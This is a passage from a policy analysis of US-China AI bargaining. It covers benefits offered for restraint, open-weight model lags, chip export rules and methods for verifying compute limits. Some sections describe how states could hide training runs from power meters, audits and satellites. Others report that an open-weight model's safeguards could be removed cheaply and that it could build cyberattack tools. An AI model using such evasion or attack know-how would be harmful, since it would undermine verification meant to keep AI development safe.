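The shared keys would do most for the weaker party, but a leader is probably least likely to agree to them. Finke assumes that nobody will have such keys and that members will keep their word mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters to a country that expects to keep trading with the others, but he is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with those that lack it.

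### Cheating in secret

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions, in each of which one side can't see what the other is doing.

In the extension with hidden research, the laggard can do research in secret while it still receives the leader's older steps. If the research goes well, it may reach transformative AI first, and if it goes badly, it is no further behind than when it signed. But using its discoveries openly would expose the secret research, and so would a failure. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never shares. For others the laggard does better by keeping its word, particularly if transformative AI is many periods away or if failures are likely or cause large losses. Sometimes this holds even if the laggard could never be caught, because research costs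 money and the leader's discoveries arrive anyway.

In the extension with hidden discoveries, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has found anything new, so the leader owes one step at fixed intervals instead of one per discovery. The gap between them then drifts, and after a long run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to hand over. Because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, the deal can collapse even though nobody has broken it. It can still work if ordinary discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and each discovery is unlikely to be the transformative one.

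These results are encouraging, but in each extension only one side is unable to observe the other. Two rivals that cannot see into each other's laboratories would be in a worse position. Stafford and Trager accept that some ability to detect large-scale cheating would often be necessary in practice. They also think a little cheating might help, because a laggard that can get away with a small amount of research is more willing to sign.

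### More than two players, and a gap nobody can see

With several laggards, paying one of them gains the leader much less if another keeps racing. Each laggard may also hope to benefit from threats that others make. A country such as Kenya, which would be harmed by failures but cannot threaten to build, does not appear in the model. Stafford and Trager say that their analysis covers only the welfare of the states in the race. They add that for the most dangerous technologies, humanity might be better off with a complete ban than with a deal that lets the leader continue, and that for very useful technologies, other countries might lose from any deal that slows progress.

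The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and argues that only money and physics restrain either of them. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, describes the same "dual AI races" and adds that the laboratories in each country are competing fiercely with one another. The American government does not own the discoveries it would have to share, and a Chinese promise of restraint would have to bind several companies, each of which would be afraid that another was cheating. Stafford and Trager allow for private research only where one state has better access than the other to what its companies find.

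In the model, both players also know exactly how large the gap is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2024) examines what happens when they don't. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, making a disaster more likely, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which lowers that risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

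So a leader that wants its rival to give up has a reason to show how far ahead it is if its lead is long, but may prefer to leave the rival guessing if its lead is short. A laggard that wants to be paid would like to look closer than it is, as in the bluff with the showpiece data centre. In the example, a difference of one step decides whether there is a deal. Estimates of the American lead over China range from six to twelve months, and the lead may be longer or shorter for unreleased models.

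### Eight months, or two years

With those estimates, the model can be applied to the actual negotiation. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months and thinks it may strongly affect what signatories want from an agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on AI policy towards China under President Biden, puts the lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing this year.

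He argues that China will not make a deal now because it believes it can close an eight-month gap. It will not accept limits that would stop it from catching up, and it sees safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. He would lengthen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months by closing the loopholes in chip controls. China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, he says, and depends on American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents. If the gap were wide and growing, he thinks Beijing would want a treaty that placed even modest limits on the United States. It would have little leverage in the talks, and would comply for fear of being caught.

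Mahmood, who reported in November that American policymakers want a lead of up to two years, gives the same reasoning, that China would prefer a deal now to a more lopsided one later. He finds some support in the history of arms control. Past treaties between the superpowers either capped both sides equally, as the strategic arms treaties did, or came after one side decided it could not win and should settle for second place.

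This plan accounts for only one of the two players in Stafford and Trager's model. A longer lead makes the laggard readier to sign, but it also makes the leader less willing to give anything, and in their example the leader stops sharing one step after the laggard has become willing. If the United States reached a two-year lead, China might well ask for a deal, but the Americans who now say they would negotiate would have less need to. Beijing can work this out in advance, much as the laggard in the cash deal can foresee the end of the payments, so it has a strong reason to spend those two years catching up instead of waiting for an offer.

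McGuire could answer that the United States would still want something. He accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and a long lead does not remove that danger. This is the case in which failures would harm the leader enough for it to cooperate at any gap. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an extremely dominant United States might also share some benefits with its rivals to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, though this would be harder to sell politically. Either motive could support a deal at a two-year lead, but a longer lead does not strengthen either one.

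China is also unlikely to fall so far behind that it gives up. In the example, a state far behind still earns about 3.4 for every 1.25 it spends on research, counting failures, so it never stops. Chinese companies sell AI to a very large market, and that alone would make even models two years behind the best worth building.

An earlier article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives the opposite advice. It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology gets, because if both superpowers reached transformative AI at about the same time, neither could dominate the other. More recently, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling, presumably of China's access to technology, to get a mutual deal.

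This advice conflicts with Stafford and Trager's example less than it seems to. When the gap is 1, their laggard refuses to stop if the leader continues. Under the Lawfare truce, both sides would slow down, so the laggard would not have to accept defeat. Close rivals have the most reason to trade restraint for restraint. Payment makes more sense when the laggard is further behind but still close enough to be a threat. The current gap between the United States and China could be in either range, which may explain some of the disagreement among people who want a deal.

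McGuire wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* when Xi visited Washington in September. He calls a deal "extremely unlikely today" but thinks Washington can improve the odds.

### Holding back without being paid

On 17 November 2026, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. If they are right, neither state needs an inducement to accept it.

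Whether they are right depends on which game the two countries are playing. Mahmood calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Babic and Wong (2026) think it is closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, but the stag is better for both hunters. Babic and Wong say that for the United States and China, the stag is partly trade and partly avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side has overestimated the other.

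Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone brings 3, the game is a stag hunt. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above two-thirds. If racing alone brings 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice for every value of p.

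With these figures, benefits can turn one game into the other. Giving each country an extra 2 when both hold back raises that payoff from 4 to 6, and restraint again becomes the better choice once p is above two-thirds. In the stag hunt, an extra 1 lowers the confidence each side needs from two-thirds to a half. Neither superpower is likely to pay the other directly, but an American offer to relax chip controls while both complied might have the same effect.

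The outcome of a stag hunt depends mostly on what each side believes about the other. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reported on 2 November that the US and Chinese governments had recently held what was described as their first official AI dialogue and had made it a standing mechanism. According to McGuire, they had already met once in 2024, when the Americans sent technical experts with a list of the gravest shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

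## Keeping benefits from states that do not join

If the United States and China held back on AI for their own sake, Kenya would be safer too, without having promised anything. Nobody can withhold that safety from countries outside an agreement, so it gives them no reason to join. To attract them, frontier states must offer something they can deny to outsiders, and that is hard to do with several of the things they might offer.

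### Rival and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it until they meet a condition, such as paying. Fish in the open sea are rival but not excludable, since every catch leaves fewer fish and nobody can charge for access. A television channel that only subscribers can decode is excludable but not rival, and street lighting is neither.

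A benefit can induce states to join only if it can be withheld from those that do not. The threat to withhold it is more believable if the benefit is rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others. A chip withheld from Kenya can go to a company in Texas, so someone in the frontier state gains from the refusal. A drug formula costs almost nothing to copy, so withholding it from Kenya saves nobody any money. The frontier state would be withholding it purely as punishment, and might give in once newspapers showed patients going without the drug.

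Law and technology can change both properties. The 1992 Convention made samples excludable, at least on paper, and sequencing then undid much of that.

### How gene sequences got away

The Ebola drug Inmazeb shows how a provider loses control. During the West African outbreak that began in 2014, a German research institute sequenced a strain of the virus from a survivor in Guinea. *"Just" Sharing* (Bagley, 2022) reports that the institute required anyone who wanted a physical sample to sign an agreement to negotiate with Guinea over any commercial product. But the institute also uploaded the sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the US government, without conditions.

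Regeneron, an American drug company, took the sequence from GenBank and used it in developing Inmazeb. The US government committed more than $400 million to the drug's research and development, and later contracted to buy all the company could make. Regeneron had no obligation to give Guinea anything in return, including a discount.

Guinea had other problems besides the missing conditions. The United States is outside the Convention, and Bagley notes that Guinea had no national law for users to comply with. The Guinean sequence was also useful partly because researchers could compare it with others in the database. But the sample agreement would at least have brought Regeneron into negotiations, which the upload allowed it to avoid.

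Laboratories can now sometimes rebuild the physical material from sequence data. In 2017 a Canadian team made horsepox virus from a published sequence, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a sample. Bagley reports that the researchers apparently wanted to avoid the contract attached to the sample, because its terms would have affected the sale of future products.

A 2020 study for the Convention found that none of the surveyed countries had reported receiving money from digital sequence information (DSI). Some governments responded by restricting access to sequences, claiming a share of the products, or both. In 2022 the Convention's members decided to set up a separate shared mechanism for DSI. *New benefit-sharing principles for digital sequence information* explains that they did so because the existing laws dealt with benefits from physical access. The resulting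 Cali Fund leaves the sequence databases open.

In ABS, a provider loses its payment when users get its genetic resources outside the agreement. In an AI bargain, the benefits offered as an inducement can leak. If Kenya can get for nothing what the United States offers in return for restraint, the United States loses that restraint. The leaked benefit may also be the capability that the agreement was meant to contain.

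### Six benefits, one at a time

A frontier state can easily refuse to send advanced chips, because few companies make them and governments license the exports. Chips already delivered are harder to take back. The supplier can stop further deliveries, repairs and software updates, but the chips go on working for years, and the recipient can use them to build what it promised not to build. Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power rented over the internet is more flexible, since the supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw it.

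Hosted access to a model is the easiest benefit to control. The supplier can refuse accounts to a whole country, close an account within hours, limit how far customers modify the model, and block dangerous requests. Some people will still get around a country ban through resellers or disguised connections, and some capability leaks because a developer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one.

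Once a company publishes a model's weights for download, it can no longer limit them to members of an agreement, and Dennis and colleagues say that recalling a widely distributed capability is practically impossible. A frontier state could instead send weights privately to a government it trusted, and could keep them from other states until the first leak.

Payers can withhold money at each instalment. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in cash because recipients can spend it on anything, including AI. The danger depends on what is for sale. While export rules keep advanced chips off the market, recipients will mostly spend a grant on other things, but if anyone can order the chips, recipients can use the grant to buy them.

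A supplier cannot take back what an engineer has learned, but the country that sent the engineer abroad can easily lose that knowledge if the engineer settles elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 count in which only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. The risk that training will help a programme develop frontier AI depends on the course. A nurse who learns to check an AI system's reading of an X-ray cannot train a frontier model, while an engineer returning from two years in a leading laboratory might be the person a small programme most needs.

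Medicines and other products found with AI do not spread the capability, since a patient can take a drug without access to the model that found it. A supplier can withhold doses, but it may not want to. When Ebola returned to the Congo in 2020 and 2021, the United States supplied the Ebola drug Inmazeb free, although it was buying all the doses Regeneron made. Withholding a drug punishes patients for what their government did, and an infectious disease may spread to the country that withheld the drug. Patents also publish the formula, so other manufacturers can eventually copy it. Frontier states may also want their neighbours to have AI tools for defending computer networks, whether or not those neighbours join.

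| Benefit | Can the supplier refuse it at the start? | Can the supplier withdraw it later? | Does it spread the restricted capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | yes, apart from smuggling | only future supply and support | yes, in large numbers |
| Hosted access | yes | yes, at once | a little |
| Downloadable weights | only before release | no | yes, whatever the model can do |
| Cash | yes | only unpaid instalments | if chips and experts are for sale |
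| Training of people | yes | no | depends on the subject |
| Medicines and other products | doses yes, formulas for a time | future doses | no |

### What the free models leave

A country deciding whether to join an agreement will compare the offer with what it can get without joining. For AI, that alternative is already good, because anyone can download open-weight models. A frontier state's offer of hosted access is therefore worth only the difference between its best model and the best free one.

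Suppose the value of the best AI doubles every year, and free models are as good as the best were seven months earlier. Free models then provide 2^(−7/12), or about two thirds, of the frontier's value, so the offer is worth the remaining third. If frontier AI were worth $3 billion a year to a country, free models would give it about $2 billion of that, and the offer would be worth about $1 billion.

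More generally, if the value multiplies by g every year and free models trail by L months, the offer is worth 1 − g^(−L/12) of the frontier's value:

| Yearly growth in the value of AI | Free models trail by 4 months | by 7 months | by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13% | 21% | 33% |
| 2 times | 21% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 times | 37% | 55% | 75% |

Seven months is now on the long side for general ability. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The later estimate uses an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points on that index since January 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag is four months and value doubles every year, the offer is worth only about a fifth of the frontier's value.

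The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and the UK's AI institute found one of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also overstate how well the free models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

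The growth rate is a guess and will differ between uses. A clinic that wants its letters translated may find a free model good enough, so the margin for it is close to zero. A laboratory looking for new drugs may care a great deal about having the latest model. If the value of AI keeps doubling and the lag holds steady, the margin also doubles, from $1 billion this year to $2 billion next year.

Free model weights also need computers to run on, and a country with few chips and unreliable electricity may get little out of them. The frontier state could then offer subsidised time on its data centres instead of the model. It could still withhold that time from states that do not join, and the time would be worth something even if every model were free.

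### Chinese models in American companies

Many of the best free models come from China, and they have spread within the United States. On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of an investigation begun in April. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they looked at where American companies get these models, how Chinese developers trained them, and whether the United States offers a good alternative.

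They found that American companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, run on servers in the United States, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. If large American companies with access to every frontier model often prefer a free one, Kenya's ministries may well do the same.

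The chairs worry that the free supply will not stay free. They say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. China could not recall the weights already in use, but it could stop publishing new ones, which would make both frontier states' offers more valuable. In the table, increasing the lag from four months to twelve raises the offer from 21% to 50% of the frontier's value.

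Free models also make the promise of restraint harder to keep. The chairs report that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In October Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped, at about $1,000 per attack.

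The chairs conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cyber capabilities. They are arguing for new restrictions and an American alternative, and some of their evidence is classified. Their example shows that a five-month lag gives much less protection once a five-month-old model can do serious damage. It does not show that the lag has disappeared, since five months is within the UK institute's range.

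An AI agreement aimed at such capabilities would therefore have to cover downloading as well as building. Kenya cannot train a dangerous model, so it would have no restraint to sell under an agreement that covered only building, but it can download one as easily as France can. A criminal gang can too, and paying Kenya's government would not stop the gang. Only the developers could effectively prevent this, by acting before they publish, so Zhipu and the Chinese government have something to sell and Kenya has very little.

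### Chips, and the rule on renting them

Chips are still scarce, and the United States has been working to keep them excludable. For years its rules had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips without a licence could rent them from somebody else's data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The company's foreign subsidiaries also needed a licence to buy the chips, as the office repeated in May 2026 in guidance that *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) summarises.

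A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters anywhere now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, and it also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American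 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Nobody offered China anything for accepting this, and the rule does not require restraint from China. Under the same rule, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration, announced four days earlier, but that evidently did not exempt it.

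Washington could still use the new requirements as an inducement, for example by offering to drop Malaysia's in return for a limit on training. Dennis and colleagues foresee a similar case and count it as coercion. In their case, a frontier state puts controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to relax them in an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. The governments that drew up the 1992 Convention also gave themselves the power to refuse access to genetic resources that had been free, but they were mostly the poorer side of the exchange.

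American policy on chips has also changed quickly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. One condition listed in the Federal Register was that shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what customers in the United States received. Ten months later the bureau tightened the rules on renting. The United States can clearly withhold this benefit from other states, but a recipient will find it hard to plan around a benefit that changes so often.

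The November rule does not restrict the export of model weights. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had put an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the new rule formally removes that control. Export rules now restrict chips much more tightly than the models made with them.

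### Did help with reactors spread the bomb?

People have long asked whether nuclear aid, offered as an inducement, spreads the capability it is meant to persuade states to give up. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and several political scientists have asked whether this case was typical.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) draws on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers only help with bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. He found that recipients were more likely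 to acquire nuclear weapons, even after allowing for their wealth and the dangers around them. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) covers the aid that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members. States whose projects involved the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons work.

These studies share two weaknesses. First, only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases weigh heavily in any estimate of who succeeds, and even a large relative increase in risk starts from a very low level. Second, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek nuclear help, so some of the apparent effect of that help may be due to the government's existing desire for a bomb.

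Two later studies point the other way. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or build the bomb. He argued that these programmes increase a country's technical ability, but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue weapons, even after accounting for states with little interest in the bomb being more likely to sign.

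Both sets of findings may be right, because aid can make a bomb easier to build while membership makes a government less likely to try. The case against aid seems strongest for plants and knowledge closely tied to making bomb material, and weakest for ordinary power stations, although Fuhrmann found a risk even in his much broader category of aid.

### Chips or an account

Advanced chips are more like a uranium enrichment plant than a power station. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, if the uranium is run through for longer, material for a bomb. Similarly, the same chips can answer questions for a hospital or train a new model. Hosted access is more like selling reactor fuel, because the customer gets the electricity without owning the enrichment plant. The nuclear evidence suggests that a frontier state that wants restraint should offer hosted access before it offers chips.

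The number of chips matters as well. Suppose the United States gave Kenya 760 H100s, about the threshold in the November rule. If each chip performs a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the lower end of Stauffacher's limit, but a strong model may need far less. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model released in January 2026. Kenya's chips could perform that many in a little over seven months.

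Kenya would gain little by doing so, since it can download Kimi K2.5 for free. A gift of this size would be more worrying in a country that wanted a specialised model, such as one trained on dangerous pathogens, and somebody would have to check how it used the chips. But a few hundred chips can run a lot of hospital software.

Free models also make it less dangerous for a recipient to depend on hosted access. If the United States closed Kenya's accounts, Kenyan hospitals could move to an open-weight model a few months behind, provided they had somewhere to run it and had planned for the switch. DoorDash's estimate of six months to switch one model shows why the planning matters. A package of frontier accounts and a modest number of chips would give Kenya most of the benefit and a fallback if the accounts closed. Kenya could run a downloaded model on those chips, and no foreign government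 could switch it off, though without new releases the model would fall further behind every month.

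## Checking compliance: tracing use and proving absence

Kenya has to show that the Swiss drug company used its bacteria, and one good piece of evidence, such as a Kenyan gene in a patent application, may be enough. If the United States gave Kenya those chips in return for restraint, it would need to know that Kenya had not trained or acquired a forbidden model anywhere, whether on those chips or on computers it rents abroad, and no single piece of evidence can establish that.

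Under access and benefit-sharing (ABS), officials check the user of the genetic resources, which owes the money, whereas inspectors in an AI bargain would mainly check the state that receives the money.

### Following a sample to a product

Under the Nagoya Protocol, Kenya can register the company's permit in an online clearing house, which makes it an internationally recognised certificate. Governments of countries where the material is used choose checkpoints, such as research funders, patent offices or drug regulators, and a company that reaches one has to say where its material came from. An official should then be able to trace a bacterium from a permit in Nairobi to a drug on sale in Geneva.

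In practice the trail is easy to lose, because several laboratories may pass the culture on before anyone makes a drug from it. Sequence data are even harder to trace. Raposo, Faggionato and colleagues (2026) report in *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* that the GenBank database distributes about 1.3 terabytes a month, and that automated downloads account for about 53 terabytes more. Other databases and AI models then combine the sequences and pass them on again. The 2024 decision behind the Cali Fund asks databases to record where each sample came from, if known, but this record doesn't show who later used the sequence. The Cali Fund avoids the problem by asking companies to pay according to their size and sector, so an accountant can do most of the checking.

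Love, of Knowledge Ecology International, expects AI to make tracing even harder. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of viral sequences and uses it to design a vaccine. Training blends the sequences into shared parameters instead of storing each one as a separate record, and further training changes those parameters again. Love thinks nobody can prove that one country's virus led to the vaccine unless the model has memorised a sequence outright. He adds that tracking rules slow research in an outbreak, when scientists need to pool sequences quickly with clinical and other data.

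That is another reason why he would rather check companies when they sell. Under his draft text for the Pandemic Agreement, a company that wanted to register or sell a pandemic vaccine in a member country would have to show a contract with the WHO on access to such products, whether or not it had used a virus from the shared system. The plan works only if enough large markets enforce it. Love says the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce it or doubt that others would.

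Negotiators have stayed closer to tracing. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported in February 2026 that the pandemic system should make pathogen sharing traceable and tie it inseparably to benefits. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, object to any version that requires countries to share but lets companies choose whether to join. Love's rule would partly meet that objection, since a company could not sell its vaccine without a contract.

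An AI bargain can't copy his solution. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, but a government can train a model to help its own hackers and never sell it. Inspectors would therefore have to look for the training run or the model itself.

### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work for AI into three tasks. Inspectors must stop known chips from doing forbidden work, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden chips. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first.

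New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the goods that nuclear exporters control, each of which has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could record every advanced chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Export rules already require sellers to ask where some chips are going.

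They would have much more trouble with chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has located the data centres of only 15% of the total. Further work could probably identify many of the other owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. About 32,000 of those, running in one place for three months, could perform 10²⁶ operations, if each performs the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100. A registry would also miss a state that rents computing power in a country outside the agreement.

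Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, where a cryptocurrency mine can be mistaken for a data centre because it draws as much steady power.

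Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A determined state might conceal 10,000 or more, although Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 would be difficult.

### Watching a data centre that everyone knows about

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work, such as answering hospital staff's questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes doing this with a power meter on the building's supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace. Chips answering questions from many users don't produce this regular rhythm. The inspectors would own the meter, so they would not have to trust the operator's software.

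In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to disguise a run, and only greatly varying the amount of work in each step worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but after a full day the method still caught 87% of runs. In small experiments, models trained this way needed at least 93% more computing to learn as much.

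These are good results for a cheap device, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar cycle can set off the alarm, and a large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, in which case inspectors would need a second meter closer to the chips. Inspectors also can't easily use the method to distinguish a forbidden run from a smaller, permitted one.

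A state could instead declare its training runs and let auditors check the declarations, perhaps by rerunning part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have AI companies log every job on their chips, with its user, model, data and chip-hours. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

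Hiding 6% of compute matters more when the cheater has more chips. A company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000, which would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. A country with 50,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000 and would need more than two and a half years. Spending records would not help catch the large company either. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. Auditing therefore works better on a lagging country with few chips than on the frontier states.

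Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in slowing the connections between chips, because a large training run needs fast connections and answering questions does not. They also warn that a state could split a run across several smaller data centres that would not look suspicious individually.

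Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added security processor that could prove what a chip had done or block forbidden work. Inspectors would take apart about one finished device in a thousand to look for tampering. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but with 100 the chance falls to about 10%. Chips without the processor would need separate monitoring, and inspectors would have to register the large stocks that already exist.

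### Inspectors, informants and stolen models

An inspector with access to the chips can learn more than any meter can record, but needs to know which building to visit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking the designs of nuclear plants. AI inspectors could check the plans of new data centres for hidden rooms and ask suppliers of specialised equipment who their customers are. Neither approach would do much against a secret site with good security, such as the underwater data centres that Baker and colleagues mention.

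States may also refuse visits that reveal too much. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for it because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies guard their training methods closely, so they would probably raise the same objection.

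Some of the best-known cases of cheating were discovered because people reported them. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA sent inspectors afterwards. Draft AI agreements therefore include protection for whistleblowers. But both programmes employed many people, and fewer people would be in a position to notice and report a few dozen engineers working in a converted warehouse.

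None of these methods would reliably catch a state that acquired a model someone else had trained. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. About 13 H100s have enough memory to hold them, which is too few to stand out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A state could stay under that limit and still run the stolen model for a small team, though not for a whole country. As with open-weight models, the checks would have to start with the developer.

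### A limit that gets easier to pass under

Most of these methods detect training runs by their size, so many agreements would define a forbidden run by the number of operations it uses. That limit is easy to write into a treaty, but it becomes less effective as better training methods reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 36). The table shows how many H100s a state would need to finish it in three months, at the speed assumed above.

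| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s for a three-month run | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | large cooling plant, visible to satellites |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 5 MW | satellites may miss it |
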